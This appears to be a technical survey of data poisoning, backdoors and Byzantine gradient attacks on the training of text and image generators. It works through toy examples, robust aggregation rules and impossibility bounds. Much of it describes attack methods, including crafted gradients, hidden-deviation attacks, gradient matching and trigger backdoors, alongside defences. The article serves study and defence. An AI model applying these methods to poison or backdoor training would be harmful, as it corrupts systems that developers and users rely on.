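# Adversarial perturbations and gradient manipulation in the training of text and image generators

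## How text and image generators are trained, and where training can be attacked

A text or image generator is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The gradient gives the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and how steeply it would rise, so the program moves the parameters the opposite way. The program computes the gradient from training examples, so anyone who supplies examples can influence it. Attackers can plant data, often altered using gradients from their own model. When several parties train one model together, an attacker can send false gradients instead of planting data.

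### Two losses and one update rule

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A token that the model expected with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one that it expected with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a typical pipeline. Developers pre-train on raw internet text with this objective, then fine-tune on a smaller set of ideal assistant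 answers with the same objective, and only afterwards turn to human preferences and reinforcement learning.

For pictures the standard case is the latent diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from a compressed representation of pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which shrinks a picture $x$ to a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder, which turns latents back into pictures. A second network then learns to denoise. Its training step follows the recipe in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021): draw a picture, a timestep $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, mix picture and noise in proportions that depend on $t$, and have the network predict the noise. With a caption $y$ and a text encoder $\tau_\theta$, the loss is

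$$L_{\text{image}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess at the noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pictures, captions, noise and timesteps. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to diffusion models, give the same formula for text-to-image models. Some newer generators differ in form. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), which introduced SD3-Turbo, uses a "rectified flow" version that mixes picture and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$ and measures the error in an estimate of the clean picture. That is still a squared error averaged over random noise, so an attacker can still take its gradient, but a perturbation tuned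 to one loss carries no guarantee under the other.

The image loss depends on random draws that the text loss lacks, which puts an attacker at a disadvantage. Someone who supplies a picture controls $x$ and perhaps $y$, but the trainer draws new values of $\epsilon$ and $t$ each time the picture is used. The attacker therefore cannot fit a perturbation to one known training step and has to find one that works on average over the draws. The perturbation also has to pass through the encoder, which Rombach and colleagues built to drop imperceptible detail. However, the encoder is also a neural network, so it could be a target too.

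Text and image training share the update rule. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_k),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. This is stochastic gradient descent. Practical variants add momentum or rescale the step for each parameter, but they too start from the batch mean. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, spell out the assumption underneath: if the trainer picks batches at random, the batch gradient equals the gradient over the whole dataset in expectation, while any single batch may lie very far from it. The sum also keeps no record of which example contributed what.

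### A batch of four

For a model with one parameter $w$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, the gradient is $w - y$. If $w$ starts at 0 and all four examples in a batch have $y = 1$, each gradient is $-1$, and so is their mean. The update moves $w$ from 0 to $\eta$, towards the correct value of 1.

Now an attacker changes one $y$ to $-7$. That example's gradient becomes $0 - (-7) = +7$, and the mean becomes $(-1-1-1+7)/4 = +1$. The step reverses, and $w$ moves down to $-\eta$ instead of up to $\eta$, even though the other three examples are unaltered. If training continues on the same batch, $w$ settles at the average of the four targets, which is now $-1$ instead of 1.

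With a bigger batch, an attacker needs a larger gradient, but the weakness remains. Reversing the step in the same way with one example in a batch of 1,000 takes a gradient of $+1{,}999$, and a plain mean does nothing to limit it. A dishonest participant in shared training can send that number whether or not any example could produce it. Someone who can only plant data has to find a real example that produces the right gradient, and a single example that looks innocent will rarely produce one that large. Defenders can clip outsized gradients, or replace the mean with robust aggregation, a rule whose result a minority of contributors cannot move arbitrarily far.

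### Adversarial perturbations

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which is how the loss changes as they change. The same calculus gives the gradient with respect to the input while the parameters stay fixed. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a model's gradients, that makes the model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs changed this way, and the definition is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda that looks the same to a person after the change but makes the network give a wrong answer.

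In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If an output is a weighted sum of pixel values, and every value moves by a tiny amount $r$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output rises by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Their method takes one such step, using only the sign of the gradient for each value. It favours speed over quality, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and taking many smaller steps gives better results.

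Projected gradient descent is the usual form of the many-step method. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Writing $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\alpha$ for the step size, each round computes

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{r}\left(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta_k, y)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_r$ brings the result back within the limit. If the limit applies to each entry of $\delta$ separately, the projection sets entries above $r$ to $r$ and entries below $-r$ to $-r$. The plus sign means that each step moves $\delta$ in a direction that increases the model's error on the true answer $y$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that answer and changes the plus to a minus, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes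 for the one-step version.

Text is harder to perturb than images because a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and because swapping a word may change the meaning of the sentence. Vassilev and colleagues name both problems as the main difficulties for attacks on language. Attackers of text models can still compute gradients with respect to the internal numbers that represent each token, but they then have to convert the altered numbers back into real words.

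The formula also needs $\theta$, which an outsider often lacks. Such an attacker usually computes perturbations on a surrogate, a model they hold and use in place of the victim's. This can work because perturbations often carry over between networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that this happens even when the networks have different numbers of layers or different training examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, earlier research found that how well perturbations carry over depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

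### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Most of the literature on adversarial perturbations concerns trained models. The attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and alters a single input to make the model answer it incorrectly. Prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules are also attacks of this kind.

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker's choice of $\delta$ now changes the parameters themselves, which makes the problem a nested one:

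$$\max_{\delta}\; A(\theta^*(\delta)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $A$ measures the attacker's success, $\theta^*$ is the model trained on the $n$ examples, and $\delta_i$ is zero for every example the attacker cannot change. Testing a single candidate $\delta$ exactly would require a full training run, which is infeasible for a large generator. Attackers therefore use approximations such as gradient matching, in which they craft examples whose gradient points in a chosen direction.

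Defenders train on perturbed data as well. In adversarial training, they compute the worst perturbation within a set limit around each example and train the model to answer correctly on the perturbed version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies this procedure with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Adversarial training was designed to counter attacks on finished models, and whether it helps against poisoning is a separate question.

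### What an attacker can touch

Training images and text are the easiest targets for an attacker to reach because developers scrape them from many public sources. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

Attackers can also target image generators through captions, since the loss above ties each picture to its text. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they change the label, the input or both, and here the caption serves as the label. A "clean-label" attack leaves labels correct and perturbs only the input, so a reviewer who compares picture and caption finds nothing wrong. The distinction fits language models poorly because the label in pre-training is the next token, so whoever writes the passage writes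 both the input and the label.

An attacker can harm a model by changing only the order of its training data. Shumailov and colleagues ranked examples by their loss on a surrogate model, then fed them to the victim model in a harmful order. This works because each gradient depends on the steps before it. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, their strongest reordering cut a classifier's test accuracy from 90.5% to 26.1%, though they tested only image and news-text classifiers, not generators.

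Training shared among several parties can also be attacked. In federated learning, the parties keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. In a gradient attack, someone sends false gradients or parameter updates into this process. The literature calls this "model poisoning", a term Vassilev and colleagues also use for tampered models from a supplier. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any attack that modifies the training procedure.

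In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers of one network and pass activations (the intermediate results) forward and gradients back. An attacker who controls a machine in the middle can falsify both. A single pipeline has no second copy of that machine's output to compare with, so defences that outvote a deviant contribution cannot work. Vassilev and colleagues do not mention these signals in their list of six capabilities of attackers on predictive systems.

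Their list includes the training code. An attacker who can change a third-party library or the random number generator may not need to poison any data. Ordinary software security is more useful against such attacks than work on gradients.

### What an attacker can want

An availability attack is meant to make the whole model useless or to stall its training. The altered batch of four is a small example, since $w$ ends at $-1$ and every prediction is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal such damage.

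A targeted error is narrower. The attacker wants the model to give the wrong output on a few chosen inputs, without adding a mark to them at the time of use, and to behave correctly on all others.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The batch of four can show why this may take so little data. Give every example a marker $s$, equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and let the model predict $w + vs$, where $v$ is a second parameter. The attacker sets $s = 1$ on the altered example alone. Gradient descent with small enough steps ends at $w = 1$ and $v = -8$, which fits all four examples perfectly. The model then gives the right answer, 1, for inputs without the trigger and $-7$ for inputs with it. Because $s$ is zero in the three unaltered examples, they contribute nothing to the gradient for $v$ and so do not counteract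 the attacker's effect on it. An availability attack, by contrast, has to outweigh the unaltered data. Real networks share parameters between tasks far more than this toy model does, but the two attacks still differ in this way.

Vassilev's slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) state that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. The slide doesn't specify the model, the attacker's goal or the training set, so the figure suggests that tiny shares are sometimes enough but doesn't establish a threshold.

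Some attackers want private data. Wei and colleagues describe how diffusion models memorise details of training pictures and can reproduce them. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning as one way to compromise privacy in generative systems.

These categories were developed for classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. Fendley and colleagues argue that they do not cover models that write whole passages. An attacker may want every answer on a political topic to lean one way, or an insult to appear somewhere in the output, and measuring success then requires a scoring function specific to that goal.

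### What theory, experiments and observation can each show

A security proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that it depends on those assumptions, such as a bound on the share of dishonest contributors or a loss function with a convenient shape. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs that some cryptography has, and that proofs of the limits of common countermeasures have begun to appear.

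Experiments can use real generators and show that an attack works under stated conditions. Fendley and colleagues list measures to look for, including the attack's success rate, the model's performance on clean inputs, and persistence (whether the effect survives further training). They also note that many poisoning experiments assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which makes the attack look more effective. Experiments on defences tend to overstate how well the defence works, because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers got past 13 published defences for finished models in one study and 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples in another.

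Observations outside the laboratory can show which methods attackers use in practice. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues report, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than computing gradients. They were attacking a trained model, so researchers could look for evidence in the inputs. Poisoning a model during training leaves much less evidence, and a good backdoor doesn't reduce performance on clean inputs, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist.

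## What has been proved about corrupted gradients and corrupted data

### One participant can set the average

In shared training, each machine (a "worker") sends its gradient to a server, which usually averages the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest worker can turn this average into any vector. The literature calls such workers Byzantine, whether they are attackers or machines that malfunction and send nonsense.

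The proof takes one line. Suppose the server computes a weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the vectors from $n$ workers, with no weight equal to zero, and the attacker controls $V_n$. To turn the sum into a chosen vector $U$, the attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right).$$

Changing the weights doesn't help, because the formula works for any nonzero weight. The server could give the attacker a weight of zero, but only if it knew which worker was the attacker.

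In the batch of four from the previous section, the three honest gradients are all $-1$. An attacker who wants the average to be $a$ sends $4a + 3$, since $(-1-1-1+4a+3)/4 = a$. The earlier $+7$ is the case $a = 1$. Sending $+3$ makes the average zero and stalls training, and sending $4{,}003$ moves $w$ a thousand units in the wrong direction. The median stays at $-1$ whatever the attacker sends, because the two middle values of the four are always $-1$.

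To hit a target exactly, an attacker has to know what the other workers will send. Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers know this, know the server's aggregation rule, and can collude. An attacker who knows less is less precise but can still send a vector long enough to outweigh everyone else's.

### Rules that limit a minority

A real gradient has one entry per parameter, so the median can be extended to it in several ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each entry, drops a fixed number from both ends and averages the rest. With one value dropped from each end, the trimmed mean of the batch of four is again $-1$.

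Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one worker's vector and discards the others. A simple version would pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the rest, but two attackers can defeat it. One sends a vector very far away, which drags the centre of the whole group towards it, and the other sends a vector at that new centre and wins. Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. If at most $f$ of the $n$ workers are dishonest, each vector gets the score

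$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ vectors closest to $V_i$, and the lowest score wins. An attacker can still win, but only with a vector close to a group that must include honest workers. The server has to compare every pair of workers, so the cost grows with the square of their number.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which keeps every contribution but limits how far each can move the average. The server starts from a reference point, such as the result of the previous round. If a contribution lies further from that point than a set radius $\tau$, the server moves it in to distance $\tau$ before averaging. Attackers who make up a share $\delta$ of the workers can therefore shift the average by at most $\delta\tau$ in one pass. With a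 reference point of $-1$ and $\tau = 2$, the attacker's $+7$ in the batch of four becomes $+1$ and the average is $-0.5$, so the attacker still weakens the step but can't reverse it.

The rules tolerate different shares of attackers. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that median-based rules fail once more than half the workers are Byzantine. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) puts the design limit of the trimmed mean just under half, or 24 of 50 workers. Krum's proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows 23 of 50. The proof also requires at least five workers to cover one attacker, so it doesn't apply to the batch of four. Bulyan, which uses Krum to make a shortlist and then takes its trimmed mean, allows $(n-3)/4$, or 11 of 50. Centred clipping has no sharp cut-off within a single pass because the damage grows in proportion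 to $\delta$, and Karimireddy and colleagues intend it for a small fraction of dishonest workers.

Being under the limit doesn't guarantee good training, because Krum's proof also requires honest gradients to lie close to the true gradient $g$. If $\sigma$ is the typical error in one entry and $d$ is the number of parameters, the condition is $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$, where $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $f$. With 50 workers and 10 attackers, $\eta$ is about 20, so the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than about a twentieth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the error, but the true gradient also shrinks as training approaches an optimum, which makes the condition harder to meet.

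Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the median, the geometric median and Krum can misestimate the average gradient even when every worker is honest. Suppose honest gradients are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true average is 0, but with an odd number of workers the median and Krum must return $+1$ or $-1$. If the distribution is skewed, adding workers does not close the gap between the median and the mean. In one of their examples, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26. They also trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which one digit made up half the examples and a second made up a quarter. Models trained with any of the three rules learned only those two digits.

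Gradients in language tasks are reportedly often skewed. A text generator trained on the median of its gradients could therefore lose rare words and minority languages even without an attack, because a rare legitimate example looks much like an attacker's.

### Deviations that hide among honest differences

Baruch and colleagues showed that attackers can evade early defences, which relied on malicious gradients being extreme. Honest workers send different gradients because they train on different examples, and attackers can avoid detection by staying within that variation. The attackers all send the same vector, which differs slightly from the honest average in every entry.

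In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are attackers who report values 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. They expect two honest workers to report even higher values by chance. Together these 26 workers form a majority, so the median falls on the attackers' value. Krum fails because, with so many parameters, even the best honest vector is far from the mean in a few entries, while the attackers' vector is moderately off in all of them and can end up closer to the mean overall. Attackers can estimate the honest mean and spread from the data on their own machines, so they don't need to see anyone else's.

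Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 runs below used 51 workers, and the classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The falls in accuracy are relative to that figure. About 20% of workers were dishonest in the attack on overall accuracy and 24% in the backdoor attack, where the trigger was a pattern in the corner of a picture.

| Aggregation rule | Fall in accuracy under the general attack | Triggered pictures that got the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean pictures with the backdoor |
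|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes a small deviation across all the workers. This doesn't justify using it, since any worker who knows the server averages can send $4a + 3$ instead. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers have one worker send this value in case the server averages, while the rest send the hidden deviation. In another MNIST run with a larger deviation, the backdoor reached 100% under averaging as well.

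The classifiers were tiny, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the weakness is general. Their result covers every rule that treats each round separately, including all those in the table. If attackers make up a share $\delta$ and honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, there are problems on which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

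where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. The number of rounds doesn't appear, so longer training can't remove the error. It is worst for flat losses, where $\mu$ is small.

In the remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, each worker sends a running average of its gradients. Random errors in an honest worker's gradients largely cancel over time. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 rounds cuts their spread by a factor of about ten, while a deviation that always points the same way stays as large as before and becomes easier to detect. They prove that this works with any robust rule that meets their definition, provided the same workers are dishonest throughout. If attackers can return under new names each round, no method can avoid the error, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. The proof also assumes that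 all honest workers draw from the same data, which is rarely true when the data belong to different people.

### A floor under every rule's error

When honest workers have different data, no rule can always tell them from attackers. Suppose the server receives $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+7$, and one of the four workers is known to be dishonest. If the $+7$ is false, the honest average is $-1$. But the $+7$ may come from an honest worker with unusual data and one of the $-1$s may be false, in which case the honest average is $(-1-1+7)/3 = 5/3$. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases and has to give one answer. The two averages are $8/3$ apart, so any answer is wrong by at least $4/3$ in one of the cases.

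El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, turn this argument into a theorem about any number of contributors. Let $N$ be the number of users, $f$ the number of dishonest ones and $\Delta$ the radius of a ball that contains all the vectors. For every rule there are inputs on which the error is at least

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta.$$

Data diversity affects the formula through $\Delta$, because the ball has to be larger when honest users differ more from one another. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues bring it in by assuming that $\Delta$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. That follows if individual entries keep their typical size as the model grows, because the length of a vector with $d$ entries of size 1 is $\sqrt{d}$. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one dishonest user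 in a thousand, they conclude that no rule can guarantee a squared error below about $10^6$.

Spread over $10^{12}$ entries, a squared error of $10^6$ is an error of only about 0.001 in a typical entry, where the honest entries have a size of about 1. The minimum error is about 0.1% of $\Delta$ for a model of any size. The harm depends on the length of the honest average, which may be far shorter than $\Delta$ because honest gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. If that average is a thousandth of $\Delta$, an error of 0.1% of $\Delta$ is as long as the average and can cancel it completely.

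The same paper gives a second bound, on privacy, that does depend on model size. Differential privacy requires that removing one user's data barely change the probability of any result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a theorem which implies that any private averaging method has, on some input, a mean squared error of at least the order of $d\Delta^2/N^2$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the strength of the privacy guarantee. If $\Delta$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, accuracy then requires many more users than parameters. DP-SGD, gradient descent that clips each example's gradient and adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, usually offers a weaker guarantee. It protects individual examples rather than all of a user's data, so a person who contributes many examples gets much less protection.

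### Whether language models meet the conditions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large $\Delta$ in language. People complete "my name is" or "vaccines are" in different ways, and software can often identify an author from style alone. Each person also supplies little text compared with the number of parameters, $d$. A gradient averaged over $m$ samples typically differs from its true value by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread in one entry, so even people who write alike can produce very different gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite evidence that the lengths of gradients on language data follow a power law, with a few gradients much longer than the rest.

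These reasons make it plausible that honest gradients are long compared with their average. However, the growth of $\Delta$ with $\sqrt{d}$ is an assumption presented without a measurement on a language model. If individual gradient entries shrink as models grow, $\Delta$ can stay constant, and the claim that larger models are harder to secure loses its support.

A developer that owns all the machines can shuffle the corpus and give each machine a random mix. Honest gradients then differ only through sampling, and larger batches bring them closer together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that such training can be secured if most machines are honest and have enough data. But shuffling also spreads poisoned documents across all the machines, so a vote among machines can't isolate them. The bound applies again if each author or website counts as a contributor, and it applies most directly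 to federated training on people's phones.

A server can also avoid the bound by knowing more about the contributors. The theorem allows any set of $N - f$ users to be the honest one, so a server that knows some sources are genuine can rule out some of the cases that lead to the bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying data providers. The bound is also of little use for assessing backdoors. In the toy model with a trigger, honest examples contributed nothing to the gradient for the trigger's parameter, so a very small error in the average could build up there with nothing to counteract it.

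Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the differences between honest workers. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, note that robust aggregation still leaves a lasting error when workers' data differ. They use gradient coding, in which several workers compute gradients for the same portions of data. Existing versions can identify dishonest workers and remove the error entirely, but they require much more computation. Li and colleagues use a version that requires less computation, in which each worker averages gradients over several overlapping portions, so that honest messages are more alike before the server applies a robust rule. Every worker needs a copy of the whole dataset, which a company can arrange in its own data centre but which federated learning is designed to avoid.

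### From false gradients to poisoned data

Most people who could tamper with a generator's training can supply only data. An attacker who can send false gradients can do any damage that poisoned data can, by computing the gradients of the poisoned examples and sending those. It is harder to determine whether poisoned data can do everything false gradients can.

For simple models, corrupted data can have the same effect as a corrupted gradient. In the one-parameter example the gradient is $w - y$, so an attacker can produce a gradient $G$ by planting an example with $y = w - G$. This $y$ depends on $w$, but the attacker can also make $w$ settle at a chosen value $t$ by planting a single fixed example with $y = 4t - 3$, because $w$ settles at the average of the four targets. Choosing $t = -1$ gives $y = -7$, the value in the original attack.

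Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a general version for personalised federated learning, in which each participant has their own model and the system ties these models together. They assume that the system learns reliably, meaning that enough honest data from a participant brings that participant's model close to the truth. An attacker can exploit this reliability by inventing a false model and labelling data with it. The system then learns the false model just as reliably, and the ties between models spread the effect to the other participants' models.

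According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the proof covers linear and logistic regression and requires a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could end up. In that setting, the bounds on robust averaging also apply to poisoned data, and a defence that fails against false gradients also fails against poisoned data.

The training losses of text and image generators are not convex, and training examples can't produce every possible gradient. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and a label, while even the small network that Baruch and colleagues used on that dataset had about a million parameters, so one picture can produce only a small fraction of the possible gradients. The discrete tokens of text and the random noise in diffusion training make a chosen gradient even harder to produce.

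### Making data that produces a chosen gradient

An attacker may not need to reproduce a gradient exactly if one that points in roughly the right direction is good enough. Gradient matching works on this principle. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give a picture $x_t$ the wrong label $y_a$. The gradient $g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_a)$ shows how the parameters would change if someone trained directly on that mistake. The attacker then perturbs $P$ other pictures, leaving their labels correct, so that their average gradient $g_p$ lines up with it:

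$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos(g_t, g_p), \qquad g_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A small training step of $-\eta g_p$ changes the loss on the attacker's mistake by about $-\eta\,\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert\cos(g_t, g_p)$. If the cosine is positive, the step therefore trains the model slightly toward the mistake, even though no training example contains it.

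*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the method to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping and colleagues, 2020) and reports that it has since worked on modern image classifiers, audio classifiers and language models. Those attacks aimed to cause specific behaviour. Using poisoned data to make a whole network useless is harder, because the poisoned examples have to outweigh all the others.

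Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient inversion to search for pictures that would produce something close to a malicious gradient. Researchers had developed inversion as a privacy attack, which takes a gradient that someone has sent and searches for the training example that produced it. That example must exist, but there is no guarantee that any picture will produce something close to a malicious gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues allowed only valid CIFAR-10 pictures and labels, and used three kinds of target. One reversed the average gradient, one turned it at right angles to the honest direction to stall training, and one was the hidden deviation of Baruch and colleagues.

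When the attacker controlled only 1% of contributions and sent the malicious gradients directly, all three attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained with averaging to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Poisoned data was weaker. At 1%, images built to reverse or stall training slowed it slightly at most, but those built to imitate the hidden deviation made training diverge in three of four runs. The paper describes this as the first attack to make a neural network unusable through data poisoning.

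The result depends heavily on the optimiser. Those runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, the same approach never made training collapse. When 20% of the data was poisoned to reverse training, the network still reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 67.1% without an attack, although it took 34 passes through the data instead of four. That could be expensive when training a large model, but the model would still work. Developers usually train large text and image generators with Adam or a close relative, so the Adam result is more relevant to them.

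Robust aggregation gave partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors with the best Krum scores, and set it to withstand 10% attackers. With 5% poisoned data, it rejected almost all the images meant to reverse training but accepted about 90% of those that imitated the hidden deviation, and accuracy fell sharply. However, attacks with high acceptance rates did not always succeed, and Multi-Krum made the network more robust overall.

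The attacker in these experiments is also far stronger than someone who posts pictures on the web. The attacker knows the model's weights at every step, has a separate sample from the training distribution, and inserts newly made pictures into every batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call the set-up impractical for now. The attack became less effective when they required each poisoned picture to stay close to a real one, and keeping the best version of the model from earlier in training also limited the damage. The experiments show that valid pictures can sometimes match false gradients in a non-convex network, but only for small classifiers and an attacker with access few outsiders would have.

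### What adversarial training guarantees

Robust aggregation limits the influence of each contributor. Adversarial training limits what perturbations can do by training on the worst version of each example within a set radius. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) used it against perturbed training data in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. It can work because, if the attacker has moved a picture by at most $r$, the original lies within $r$ of the poisoned copy. For example, if the attacker raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53, a defender who searches 0.03 in both directions covers 0.50 to 0.56, which includes the original value.

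In symbols, let $x_i$ be a clean example and $x_i + \delta_i$ the poisoned copy, with $\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le r$. For any parameters $\theta$,

$$L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le r} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + e, y_i),$$

because $e = -\delta_i$ is one of the candidates on the right. Averaged over all the examples, the worst-case loss on the poisoned data is at least as large as the ordinary loss on the clean data. A defender who gets the first one low has therefore got the second one low too, without ever seeing a clean example. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the perturbations.

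The inequality requires a radius at least as large as the attacker's and labels that are still correct. The defender must also find the true worst case, but projected gradient descent finds only a bad one, so the inequality may fail in practice. Even when it holds, it is useful only if the worst-case loss can be made small. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that image classifiers are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work. One standard network they examined classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack, although the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training improves on that, but if the worst-case loss is still large, the inequality allows a large error on clean data.

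The guarantee also concerns average loss. A model can do well on almost every clean example and still contain a backdoor, since the inequality doesn't cover inputs with a trigger.

The worst-case loss of a diffusion image generator has a floor that a classifier's doesn't have. A classifier can label every picture within a small radius of a cat picture "cat" and be right each time. A diffusion model has to predict the noise in a picture, and two slightly different pictures, each mixed with suitable noise, can give exactly the same noisy result. The correct predictions then differ, and no network can be right about both. A low loss also guarantees less than it does for a classifier, because a model with a small average error in predicting noise can still produce pictures with visible flaws. If the trainer compresses the pictures first and does the search on the latents, the radius has to cover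 the change in the latents, which may be large even when nobody can see the change in the picture.

For language models the argument fails earlier, because swapping a word in a training passage changes the label as well as the input. Someone who publishes new poisoned documents hasn't perturbed existing ones, so the defender's search has no clean original nearby to find.

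## Experiments in which image generators train on perturbed pictures

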